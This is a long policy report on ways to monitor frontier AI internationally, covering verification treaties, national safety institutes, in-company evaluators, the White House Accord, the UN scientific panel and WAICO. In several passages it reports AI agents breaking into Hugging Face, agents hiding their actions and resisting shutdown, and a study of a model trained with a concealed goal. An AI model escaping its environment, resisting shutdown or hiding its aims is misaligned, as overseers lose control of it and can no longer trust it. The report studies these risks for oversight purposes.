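Scher and colleagues do not expect the United States and China to trust a shared body alone, so their draft also supports each country's own efforts to verify compliance. To find existing chips, intelligence agencies and police would combine supply-chain records, data on power consumption, tips from whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at another member's request. Belfield describes a Cold War precedent for these separate national efforts. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control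 for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spying, which each side could use without the other's help. A shared technical body would matter more to the smaller members, which have no spy satellites.

The draft treaty is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, whereas ordinary oversight of civilian AI is meant to let development continue safely. The treaty would also have to cover secret government projects as well as companies. A civilian regulator can tolerate missing an occasional violation. If a single missed training run could be catastrophic, however, the treaty's inspectors need to catch virtually every one, which helps to explain the limit of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

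*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a milder agreement, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a threshold. A secretariat under their joint control would compare records of chip use with inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Development could continue, but each side would get warning of what the other was doing, which might spare it a costly emergency response. Daley thinks even this agreement would not appeal to a country that expected a large lead in AI to become permanent.

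### Vetoes, companies and unequal treatment

Even when inspectors find a violation, very little may happen. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant in August 2002, but the IAEA's board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. In AI, about the same length of time passed between the first release of ChatGPT and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The council's permanent members can also veto action against themselves or their allies. This would be a bigger problem for AI than it has been for nuclear material, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, which both have a veto.

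A treaty could bypass the council by fixing the consequences in advance. Under Belfield's chip agreement, suppliers would stop selling chips to a country that broke the rules, without a council vote. Daley's two parties would likewise agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what follows from one. Cutting off chips would work well against most countries, but poorly against the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, and it will become less effective against China as Chinese chips improve.

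*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists the prominence of private companies in AI among the common criticisms of the model. This criticism seems less serious. Private companies run many nuclear power plants, and the IAEA inspects them under agreements with the states concerned. A state that joined an AI treaty would likewise bind its developers and data centres through its own law. Belfield expects only five to ten companies to matter at the frontier, a manageable number. However, a developer in one country can rent chips in another, so the treaty would have to specify which government is responsible for the training run.

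The unequal treatment of states is a harder problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and does not oblige them to accept safeguards, although all five have voluntarily opened some civilian facilities to inspection. An AI treaty that followed this pattern would exempt the United States and China from mandatory inspection, but not Veldia.

The treaty banning chemical weapons is a better precedent. It has the same rules for every member, and its inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared stockpiles. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws a parallel between controlling the ingredients of chemical weapons and controlling AI chips. Any member of the treaty can demand a challenge inspection of another, but none did in the first 25 years, which suggests that governments are reluctant to accuse each other.

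The review also reports the criticism that AI has had no Hiroshima, no single event that persuaded every government of the danger. Belfield replied in 2024 that the main states already agreed that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing would supply more evidence. More evidence has emerged since, including the Hugging Face break-in, but the US government still opposes international regulation, so agreement that a technology is dangerous is apparently not enough to make governments want inspections.

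### The debate in 2026

Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat running for UN Secretary-General, said in September 2026 that states should regulate AI the way they regulate nuclear weapons. According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she wanted the United States and China to reach a deal. She conceded that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem but would not commit to changing which members hold a veto.

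Her comparison supports a body modelled on the IAEA less clearly than it seems to. The IAEA checks civilian nuclear material and does not count American warheads. Washington and Moscow limited their warheads through treaties that let each side send inspectors to the other's bases. A deal between the United States and China would probably look more like those treaties. Guterres made a different comparison in November, when he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, Xinhua reported.

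Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he said that anyone calling for a comprehensive ban had to explain how to verify it, which was technically almost impossible. His reasons were that the most advanced work may be secret, that AI has many users and often has military as well as civilian uses, and that it spreads quickly and can be built into many kinds of system. Most of these are reasons why nobody could police the use of AI, but they are weaker objections to inspecting the few data centres large enough to train a frontier model. Secrecy is a stronger objection to such inspections, because a government that hides its best work from its own public will not readily show it to foreigners.

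Verification has never had to be perfect, but governments have to agree on how much doubt they can accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven, and that neither number came from a seismologist. The talks failed, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

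Others in the 2026 debate gave the tools priority over the institution. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* connects this request with verification technology, which could let the two countries slow down together without trusting each other. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by a group of American, Chinese and other researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), set out three approaches to checking AI commitments, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The researchers judged that the methods varied in maturity and needed more research and testing.

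The Lowy Institute's article argues that a middle power should help to build these tools, because a country with frontier developers might be lenient with its own firms or use an inspection to spy on their rivals. Australia has no frontier developers. It has a safeguards office with long experience of nuclear and chemical verification, a new AI safety institute, and 160 data centres where researchers could test methods such as power monitoring. But the safeguards office has no remit for AI, and the AI institute has no explicit remit for verification, so the article recommends a research programme that the two would plan together. It acknowledges that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral, and proposes that Australia contribute to a multilateral body.

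The main precedent for a separate inspectorate is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 1996, because a single state could block the negotiations, Australia took the text straight to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. The treaty has never entered into force because the United States, China and several other states have not ratified it. Its monitoring stations still work, and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but on-site inspections cannot begin until those states ratify.

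## National institutes and private evaluators instead of a new body

The alternative to a new international body is to leave monitoring to the national AI safety institutes and private evaluators that already test frontier models, and to link them so that a finding in one country is recognised in others. Some evaluators now work inside a developer's offices. A new body would need years to recruit people with the same skills and persuade developers to let them in, and a treaty inspectorate can do little until enough governments have ratified the treaty.

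### The network of institutes

The British and American governments announced the first two institutes in November 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A year later, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

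China was not a founder. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that China had no official national institute in early 2025, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name is fairly accurate, because the members mostly work on how to measure what models do.

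American, British and Singaporean staff led the first joint test in November 2024, on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose parameters Meta had published. They tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to invent things when answering questions about a given text, none of which is especially dangerous. The aim was to compare methods, because institutes running the same test may get different results. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes to a prompt can significantly change a model's score.

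In 2025 the members tested two open models in ten languages, including Cantonese and Swahili, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and an AI grader's judgments of which answers were harmful sometimes differed from those of human reviewers. An institute that tested only in English could easily miss both problems.

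Another exercise that year dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, but the participants focused on problems with the test methods rather than on the models' results.

In late 2024 two members, the American and British institutes, went further and jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They reported that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. Publicly known tricks got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases.

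Scholefield and colleagues say these tests show that public bodies can audit frontier models and share what they learn across borders. The tests are a good sign, but both developers had agreed to them, and the two governments are close allies with long experience of sharing secrets. Kenya's institute might not get the same access, and a developer might not cooperate if it expected a bad result.

The network has no inspectors of its own and cannot order a company to do anything. Most of its members rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily. The main exception is the EU, whose AI Office has legal powers. Evaluations also cannot yet certify a system as safe, according to the British institute, partly because nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm.

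### A treaty that would let the institutes halt training

Scholefield and colleagues would give the institutes a much stronger role. Under their conditional AI safety treaty, the institutes would set a threshold of computing power and revise it as the technology changed. (The proposals they review suggest thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and they don't pick one.)

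Institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development. They would have more access than an ordinary user. The fullest access would let them see the model's parameters and internal calculations, and train it further to find out what it might do if others controlled it.

The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies the hazards and shows that the risk stays below a set level. Other industries already set numerical levels. The US nuclear regulator's goal for new reactors, for example, is a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. No developer can yet support a figure like that for a frontier model.

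Accredited private firms could audit the company's security and risk management. This division of labour largely follows a 2024 comparison of high-risk industries by Merlin Stein and others. They recommended private auditors where many audits are needed and the information is not very sensitive, and public auditors with security clearances where the risks are critical.

The pause is conditional. A developer could continue past the threshold unless the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, in which case the member states would have to make sure that development stopped. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would instead ban all training above a fixed limit.

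The tests needed depend on whether policymakers must prove that a model is dangerous or developers must prove that it is safe. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, assumes that the burden will fall on policymakers. A model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon, so Righetti wants tests convincing enough to justify stopping a company, such as a controlled trial with real amateurs. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would put the burden on the developer, as other high-risk industries do, though they concede that nobody can yet fully show how a model reaches its conclusions.

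The treaty is closer to Miotti and Wasil's position, because it says the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable. The institutes may have to stop every large model if they apply this strictly, since no existing test can establish that a model is safe, but they may stop almost none if they wait for proof of danger. In practice they would need a standard in between, and whoever chose it would be making the most important decision in the scheme.

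It is also unclear how an international network would make that decision. The institutes would have the authority to call for a pause, but states would remain responsible for enforcing it. Scholefield and colleagues do not explain what would happen if the British institute wanted to stop an American model that CAISI thought was acceptable. Each institute could have a veto over continued training, or they could vote, but either rule would turn the network into something much like the new international body it was supposed to make unnecessary.

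The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would need both the United States and China to be effective. They also suggest that an international institution might carry out physical inspections to reduce suspicion between states. In this mixed design, national institutes would judge the models, but another body may have to look for hidden data centres.

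### Why another country should believe the result

Even without a treaty, institutes would need some way to rely on each other's work. Scholefield and colleagues cite Marta Ziosi and others, who expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction. If only CAISI can examine the internals of an American model, Japan has to decide how much to trust CAISI's findings.

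The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical goods, has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Suppose a Korean company makes a kettle. A recognised Korean laboratory tests it against the IEC's standard, and a Korean certification body issues a certificate. If the company wants to sell the kettle in Germany, the German certification body has to accept the results without repeating the tests, except where Germany has declared a national difference from the standard. In return, assessors from other member countries regularly visit the Korean laboratory to check its staff, equipment and methods.

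AI companies would like a ban on duplicate testing, because each extra tester takes up their time and gains access to their secrets, which could then leak. But a developer can change a model after the test, and institutes are still working out how to test models, whereas a kettle has a fixed design and an agreed pass mark. A second team may therefore find a capability that the first one missed. A ban would make sense for routine tests with settled methods, but would be premature for tests of the dangerous capabilities that matter most.

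The peer assessment is easier to copy. Assessors wouldn't need to see a company's confidential model. They could give the institute a model with a planted flaw and see whether its staff found it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did something like this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it, and three succeeded. An institute that failed such a test would have trouble persuading others to rely on its reports.

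Aviation shows how one state can check others without needing them to agree on a common system. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run an International Aviation Safety Assessment programme for countries whose airlines fly, or want to fly, to the United States. If a country's regulator falls short of ICAO's standards, the FAA puts the country in Category 2. Airlines that already fly to the United States can usually keep flying there under closer supervision, but they can't add routes.

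After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not start new services to the United States, their most important foreign market, until it restored the rating in September 2023. India regained its top rating in 2015, a little over a year after losing it. Neither government could block its downgrade, as a member of an international body might have done.

The programme works because foreign airlines strongly want to fly to the United States. In AI the position is almost reversed, because many of the models that other countries want to check are American. A small state could not put pressure on the US government by threatening to downgrade CAISI. The EU might have a large enough market to try, but it would gain less from rating CAISI because its AI Office can already demand access to the models themselves. Assessment by a single state could be more useful for a country such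 as Veldia, the invented state whose only developer wants to sell abroad. If the EU assessed Veldia's regulator and published the result, other countries could use it without sending their own teams.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have recently obtained better access than most governments. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

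Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of frontier models. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

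Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions. The company wants evaluators to have the necessary expertise and to hold no shares in the developer they evaluate.

It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Accenture is a slightly awkward choice because it has a joint business with Anthropic selling Claude to large companies. This could give it a reason to please Anthropic even if it owns no Anthropic shares.

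On 5 November METR released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up AI research and development at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but the report begins with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

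METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. It used this right, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem because outside experts can't offer a different one.

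### The White House Accord and the American position

The US government has also turned to private auditors. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball explained in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the four-point plan concentrates on internal controls and independent audits. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, give their oversight staff enough authority, bring in outside evaluators and have an independent committee of the board review progress.

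The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when they agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the year. They would also announce how they would introduce controls to stop their models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board reviews by then.

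As Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that gives them four weeks to hire an auditor but sets no date for finishing the audit. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and then publish nothing for a year.

The accord doesn't define an auditor either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that it leaves open who is qualified, what independence requires and how to deal with conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring a team to look for its worst failures, or by paying the firm that designed its controls to examine a few of them. Desai is right about this gap, though she runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and so has an interest in stricter rules about who may do them.

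President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission when he listed agencies that could deal with bad actors. The omission is significant because the commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promised an audit and never had one.

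The US government has been equally clear that it does not want an international body to do the job. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the United Nations that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. Stan reports that Kratsios attended the December meeting on the accord. The president also continues to oppose federal legislation, so the government favours self-regulation at home.

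The United States doesn't object to all cooperation. When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its current name in 2025, it kept testing as one of the centre's tasks but also told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI can compare test methods with other institutes under that instruction, but it could hardly join a network with the power to halt an American training run. For now, the United States will support the network only in roughly its weakest form, and the conditional treaty would require a complete change of US policy.

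### What the Manchester Compact would add

Britain wants something firmer, though it has been vague about how firm. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four aims in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

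The commitment to independent checks is the most relevant to monitoring. The White House Accord covers six American companies, whereas the G20 includes China, India and Brazil. If all G20 members accepted that outside experts should examine frontier developers, the commitment would reach further than the institutes' network ever has, and a Chinese company that refused would be going against what its own government had agreed to.

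Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. A government without its own institute might then ask British staff for help with an evaluation, much as it might ask the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose for monitoring. But it would be relying on another state, which could withdraw the offer or give its allies priority.

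The G20 works by consensus and cannot bind its members, so the United States could weaken the text or ignore it. Britain's example may not help. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain intends to seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. This order is sensible because a British law might drive developers elsewhere, but other governments could reasonably ask why they should promise independent checks that Britain has not yet made compulsory.

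### Missing institutes, partial ones and closed doors

Most countries have no institute. The network's founding members represent 35 of the UN's 193 member states, counting all 27 in the EU. Ziosi and others recommend regional institutes, so that several states can share one team. This would be cheaper than a national institute for each, and probably quicker to arrange than a global organisation.

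A regional institute would still need access to the companies. If Veldia and its neighbours founded one, it could test any publicly available model, and it could inspect Veldia's own developer if Veldia's law allowed it. But it would have no right to examine an unreleased model in California. It would have to rely on CAISI or a private evaluator for that, and at best it might get a seat among the peer assessors who check how CAISI works.

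Those assessors matter because a government may be lenient with its own companies. The United States regards AI as a race with China, so its government would not welcome a report from its own institute of a serious flaw in a leading American model. Without falsifying anything, the institute's staff could test for fewer things or describe a worrying result as preliminary. Trager and colleagues' plan carries the same danger because it leaves the leading firms to their own regulators, so the danger isn't a reason to prefer the organisation they propose.

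Planted flaws would expose incompetence more reliably than bias, because a biased institute might work hard on the exercise and then test a real American model less thoroughly. Publishing the test methods would help a little, because outsiders could repeat the tests on the released version. Private evaluators may be a better safeguard, since they can disagree with the government in public. If METR and CAISI reached very different conclusions about one model, other countries would at least know that the disagreement needed explaining.

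But private evaluators can see only what a company shows them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, connections that might oblige an accountant to refuse an audit.

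SE Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, which answer some of the criticism by including a right to publish without a veto. The comparison with bank supervisors still fails on the central point, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. Doing so would draw public criticism, and journalists would certainly ask why.

A company could attract much less attention by narrowing access. It might leave one training run outside the agreed scope, or let evaluators question a model without seeing how it was trained. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the only team that failed to find the model's hidden goal was the one without access to its parameters or training data. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

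The right to disclose redactions is a partial remedy, since it tells readers that something is missing. A law would be a stronger remedy if it set the evaluators' minimum access and required them to give their full findings to a public institute, which could share the most serious ones with its foreign counterparts. Companies would have less freedom to choose what outsiders saw, and evaluators would keep their existing skills and working relationships. The developers' home states would have to pass such laws, above all the United States, where the president opposes such legislation.

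## The United Nations panel and the Shanghai organisation

The last option is to start from an organisation that already has members and a mandate, and add monitoring as those members come to accept it. ICAO grew this way. Its members had long since settled who belonged and how to vote, and had written standards together for decades, before ICAO began auditing member states.

The two candidates for monitoring civilian AI internationally are a UN panel of scientists and WAICO, the organisation that China launched in Shanghai. The panel has been publishing reports since July 2026, and WAICO has a signed founding agreement. Neither can inspect anything at present, so the case for them depends on what they could become.

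### Forty scientists and a yearly report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN members where the panel presents its findings. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General Guterres recommended 40 of the applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

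The members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial or professional interests that could bias them. In March they elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. No more than two members can share a nationality, so Americans can hold at most a twentieth of the seats, even though American companies build most of the leading models. This rule probably makes the panel easier for other countries to trust, but it also limits how many people with experience of training such models can join.

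The panel must write a yearly report that synthesises and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It can also publish shorter briefs on subjects it chooses, and consult outside experts informally. The panel monitors the technology, but it has no mandate to check governments or firms and no power to set rules or enforce standards. It also may not tell governments which policies to adopt.

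UN staff support the panel without reviewing its findings. At the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, governments approve the summary of each major report line by line. That takes a long time, but a government that has approved a sentence will find it hard to disown later. The AI panel can move much faster. It published its first report about four months after its first meeting, whereas a full round of IPCC reports takes five to seven years. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to anything in the AI panel's reports.

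The panel wrote its *Preliminary Report* (2026) to give governments a shared base of evidence. According to Rudaw's summary, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions and reported that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. Bengio told Reuters that science cannot currently rule out catastrophic harm as AI becomes more capable, either from a system acting alone or from malicious users (Le Poidevin).

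According to UN India's *AI explained*, the panel also looked at how governments were responding and counted more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines. These were inconsistent with each other, and hardly anyone had tested whether they worked. Companies did many of the safety assessments of their own products, and the panel called for stronger independent evaluation.

This last finding is a problem for the panel. If existing research on a frontier model consists largely of its developer's own tests, a synthesis of that research has the same weakness, however independent the panel is.

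### What the panel could say about the Hugging Face break-in

The panel's first brief, published on 21 September 2026, covered the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that let it do so. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), he said all three had now occurred together in a system outside the laboratory.

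The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It reviewed practices from aviation and medicine, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but one member, Qinghua Lu, warned that these might not be enough for more capable agents.

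This work is useful because, about two months after the incident, a government with no AI institute could read an explanation that neither OpenAI nor a rival had written. The panel could also compare the break-in with wider research on misaligned agents. Bengio stressed that the break-in was not an isolated case, though a ministry that had read only the news reports might have taken it for a freak accident.

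But nothing in UN News's account suggests that the panel had unpublished evidence, such as OpenAI's internal logs or interviews with its engineers. METR had already published one of the brief's figures, about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, in its own investigation in August. The panel can ask a company for more evidence, but the company can refuse. The panel could therefore explain an incident that OpenAI had disclosed, but could not find out whether another developer had kept a similar one secret.

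The brief also shows how hard it is for the panel to stay out of policy. UN News reported the brief as a call to adapt AI safeguards, which is close to a recommendation. If the panel goes much further, governments that dislike its conclusions could accuse it of exceeding its mandate.

### Why observation might come first

The idea for the panel came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts that Guterres convened in 2023. In an interim report that December, the group listed seven possible functions of international governance in order of how strong an institution each would need, starting with the weakest. Regular scientific assessment came first, monitoring risks and coordinating responses to emergencies came sixth, and holding states to binding norms came last.

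The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed the scientific panel and the global dialogue, but not an international AI agency. It did not rule one out, and said that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce.

There is a good argument for this order. Inspectors need to know what they are looking for, and governments are more likely to accept a list of dangers if their own scientists helped to draw it up. Climate policy developed in this way. Governments founded the IPCC in 1988, it published its first assessment in 1990, and they signed the UN climate convention in 1992. (They then spent decades failing to cut emissions as much as the science implied they should, so agreement on the evidence clearly isn't enough.)

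However, the advisory body did not specify who would decide that the risks had become serious enough to justify an agency. The scientific panel is best placed to judge, but it isn't supposed to prescribe policy. According to the panel, the dangers are no longer confined to the laboratory, and frontier development is concentrated in a few companies. One government could reasonably conclude that the condition for an agency has already been met, while another could read the same reports and ask for more research.

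The panel's work also gives governments a reason not to put off talks on inspection. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need reliable data before they regulate, but the technology may have changed by the time they have it. If governments wait until the observers have finished, they will make that delay worse. They could instead negotiate while the panel continues to report, since the science will never be complete.

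A global AI observatory would give the panel better material. The version that Mulgan and colleagues propose, with an incident database and a registry of crucial systems, would collect records continually, whereas the panel mostly reads published research. They would choose systems for the registry by how many people each one affects, how much time people spend with it and how high the stakes are. With such a database, the September brief could have compared the break-in with every other reported case in which an agent left its test environment.

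Someone would have to fill the database, though, and companies have reasons to leave out their worst failures. The EU and California already require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the authorities. As a practical first step, those authorities could pass on the main facts, without trade secrets or instructions that an attacker could use. This would require an agreement between regulators but no new international agency. It would miss incidents in countries without such a law.

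*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, proposed two separate processes. The UN would lead a broad assessment, and a separate group of scientists would continue to publish a yearly report on advanced AI. The paper suggested that one process would struggle to do both, because a report that every government is to accept needs a broad subject and wide participation, while a report on the most advanced models has to be quick and technically deep.

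This is roughly what happened, with the *International AI Safety Report* as the separate report. Bengio chaired its 2026 edition (Bengio, 2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Kenya and the EU, nominated experts to advise on it, who gave only technical feedback. Having Bengio in both processes should make them easier to coordinate, but it also makes them less useful as a check on each other, because agreement between them is weaker evidence than if different people had led them.

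Neither track gives the scientists access to unreleased models. Organising the public evidence better would help a future inspectorate decide where to look, but the most important facts about a training run may never be public.

### What WAICO's members have agreed to

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who goes through the agreement article by article, also lists Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia.

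Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Yicai reported. The founders of the network of AI safety institutes represent slightly fewer states, 35, and Kenya belongs to both groups.

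Article 2 gives the organisation broad purposes: to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and address risks together. Article 3 limits it to civilian AI and lists its functions. The organisation will match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, help members build their own capacity, and support open-source development. It will also coordinate members' strategies, rules and technical standards, and work with the UN and other organisations.

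The organisation has two organs, a Council of all the members that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can set up further bodies if it needs them and can admit observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The Council must first seek consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, as long as two-thirds of all members attend.

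With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 of those 20 could pass a decision. (Magliveras puts the figure at 13, but that is just under two-thirds of 20.) With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18 could pass a decision. So a minority of members could commit the organisation to something new. The voting rule does not give China a veto, but China will still have plenty of influence because it hosts the headquarters and is by far the largest AI power in the organisation.

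Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. That scale has ten classes of country and an extra one for the poorest. The organisation can also take money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's work. It may earn revenue from cooperative projects too, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services. Company donations would create a conflict of interest if the organisation ever had to inspect the donors.

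The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so, which left two more ratifications needed.

Magliveras worries that the organisation could start with very few members. If only three countries had ratified, two would be a quorum, and a decision would need the votes of both, or of just one if the other abstained. Such an organisation would hardly be multilateral. The problem may be temporary, because most signatories have little to lose by ratifying, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

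None of the functions Magliveras lists includes monitoring, verification or inspection. The coordination of rules and standards comes closest, but the organisation could coordinate a standard without checking whether anyone follows it. Three days after the signing, Xinhua reported that the organisation would be a platform for exchange and cooperation and would not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. Xinhua listed its priorities as building capacity in developing countries, bringing suppliers and users together, and supporting the UN. A country that joined on these terms could fairly object to being inspected later.

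### What others would like it to be

The stronger version of WAICO exists only in commentary. Jianyun Huang, a researcher in international law at Sun Yat-sen University in China, proposes it in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Huang's version of WAICO would write binding safety standards, monitor compliance, run an incident-reporting system and evaluate frontier models at its own facility. States would first sign a general convention, then add protocols with specific duties as they became willing to accept them. Civil society and technology developers would have formal seats, and richer members would pay into a fund for transferring technology to poorer ones.

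The real agreement could support much of this. The Council could create an evaluation body by a two-thirds vote, and the body could test any model that its developer had released publicly. But this vote would not by itself give the body's staff a right to enter a data centre in Indonesia or Brazil. Members would have to agree separately to admit them, probably in a protocol of the kind Huang describes, and then write that duty into their own laws. They would then be negotiating much the same things as the founders of a new inspectorate, although they would already have a secretariat.

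Unlike the network of institutes, WAICO has the advantage of including China. The strongest developers outside the United States are Chinese, and China could order them to admit WAICO's evaluators. If it did, other members would learn things about Chinese models that no foreign public body can now demand to know. But people outside the organisation might not believe the results. Its headquarters are in Shanghai, and China is the only member with leading developers, so many governments would see an evaluation as China certifying itself.

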